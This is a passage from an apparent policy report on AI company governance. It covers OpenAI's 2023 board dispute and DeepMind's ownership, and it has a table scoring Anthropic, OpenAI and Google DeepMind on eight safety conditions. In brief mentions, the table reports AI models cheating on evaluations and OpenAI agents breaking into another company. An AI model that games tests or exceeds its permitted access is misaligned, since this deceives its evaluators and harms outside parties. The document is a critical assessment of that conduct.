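OpenAI's history also shows that legal power over an AI company may not be enough to restrain it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board explained its decision badly, and its reasons may not have concerned safety. Even so, directors who try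 to restrain a leading AI company need the support of its staff, who often own shares in it.

Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes through a special class of shares. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more legal independence, partly so that no single company would control powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Founders with that much control could protect DeepMind from impatient shareholders better than any trust could if they cared about safety, but the public would then be relying on their character, which this condition is meant to avoid.

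The table assesses the three companies against all eight conditions, using their pledges and pauses as well as the evidence on inspection, law and ownership.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured advantage | Partly: cheats far less than xAI's model, but more than OpenAI's best | Partly: lowest cheating rate, but its agents broke into another company | Partly: best model beats xAI's, but another did worst of all |
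| Stopping rule | Partly: promises to delay in two narrow situations | Partly: a Charter clause with vague conditions | Partly: a safety framework it can revise |
| Outside judge | No: METR can disagree in public but can't decide | No: its own foundation's committee decides | No: Google decides |
| Costs borne | Yes: refused the Pentagon's terms, and delayed a model | Partly: paused work, but after failures | Unclear: no comparable sacrifice known, and dropped its weapons ban |
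| Free inspection | Partly: evaluators inside, but heavy redactions | Partly: outside tests and one investigation by METR | Partly: outside tests of some models |
| Support for binding laws | Partly: backed SB 53 and a power to block models, but helped weaken SB 1047 | Partly: opposed SB 1047, now calls for regulation | No: opposed SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53 |
| Copied by rivals | Partly: frameworks and filters, though others also pressed for them | Unclear: loss figures are too recent | Unclear: no well-documented case |
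| Owners can't override | Partly: a large majority of shareholders can change the Trust | Partly: the foundation is in control, but shares directors with the company | No: Alphabet's founders hold about half the votes |
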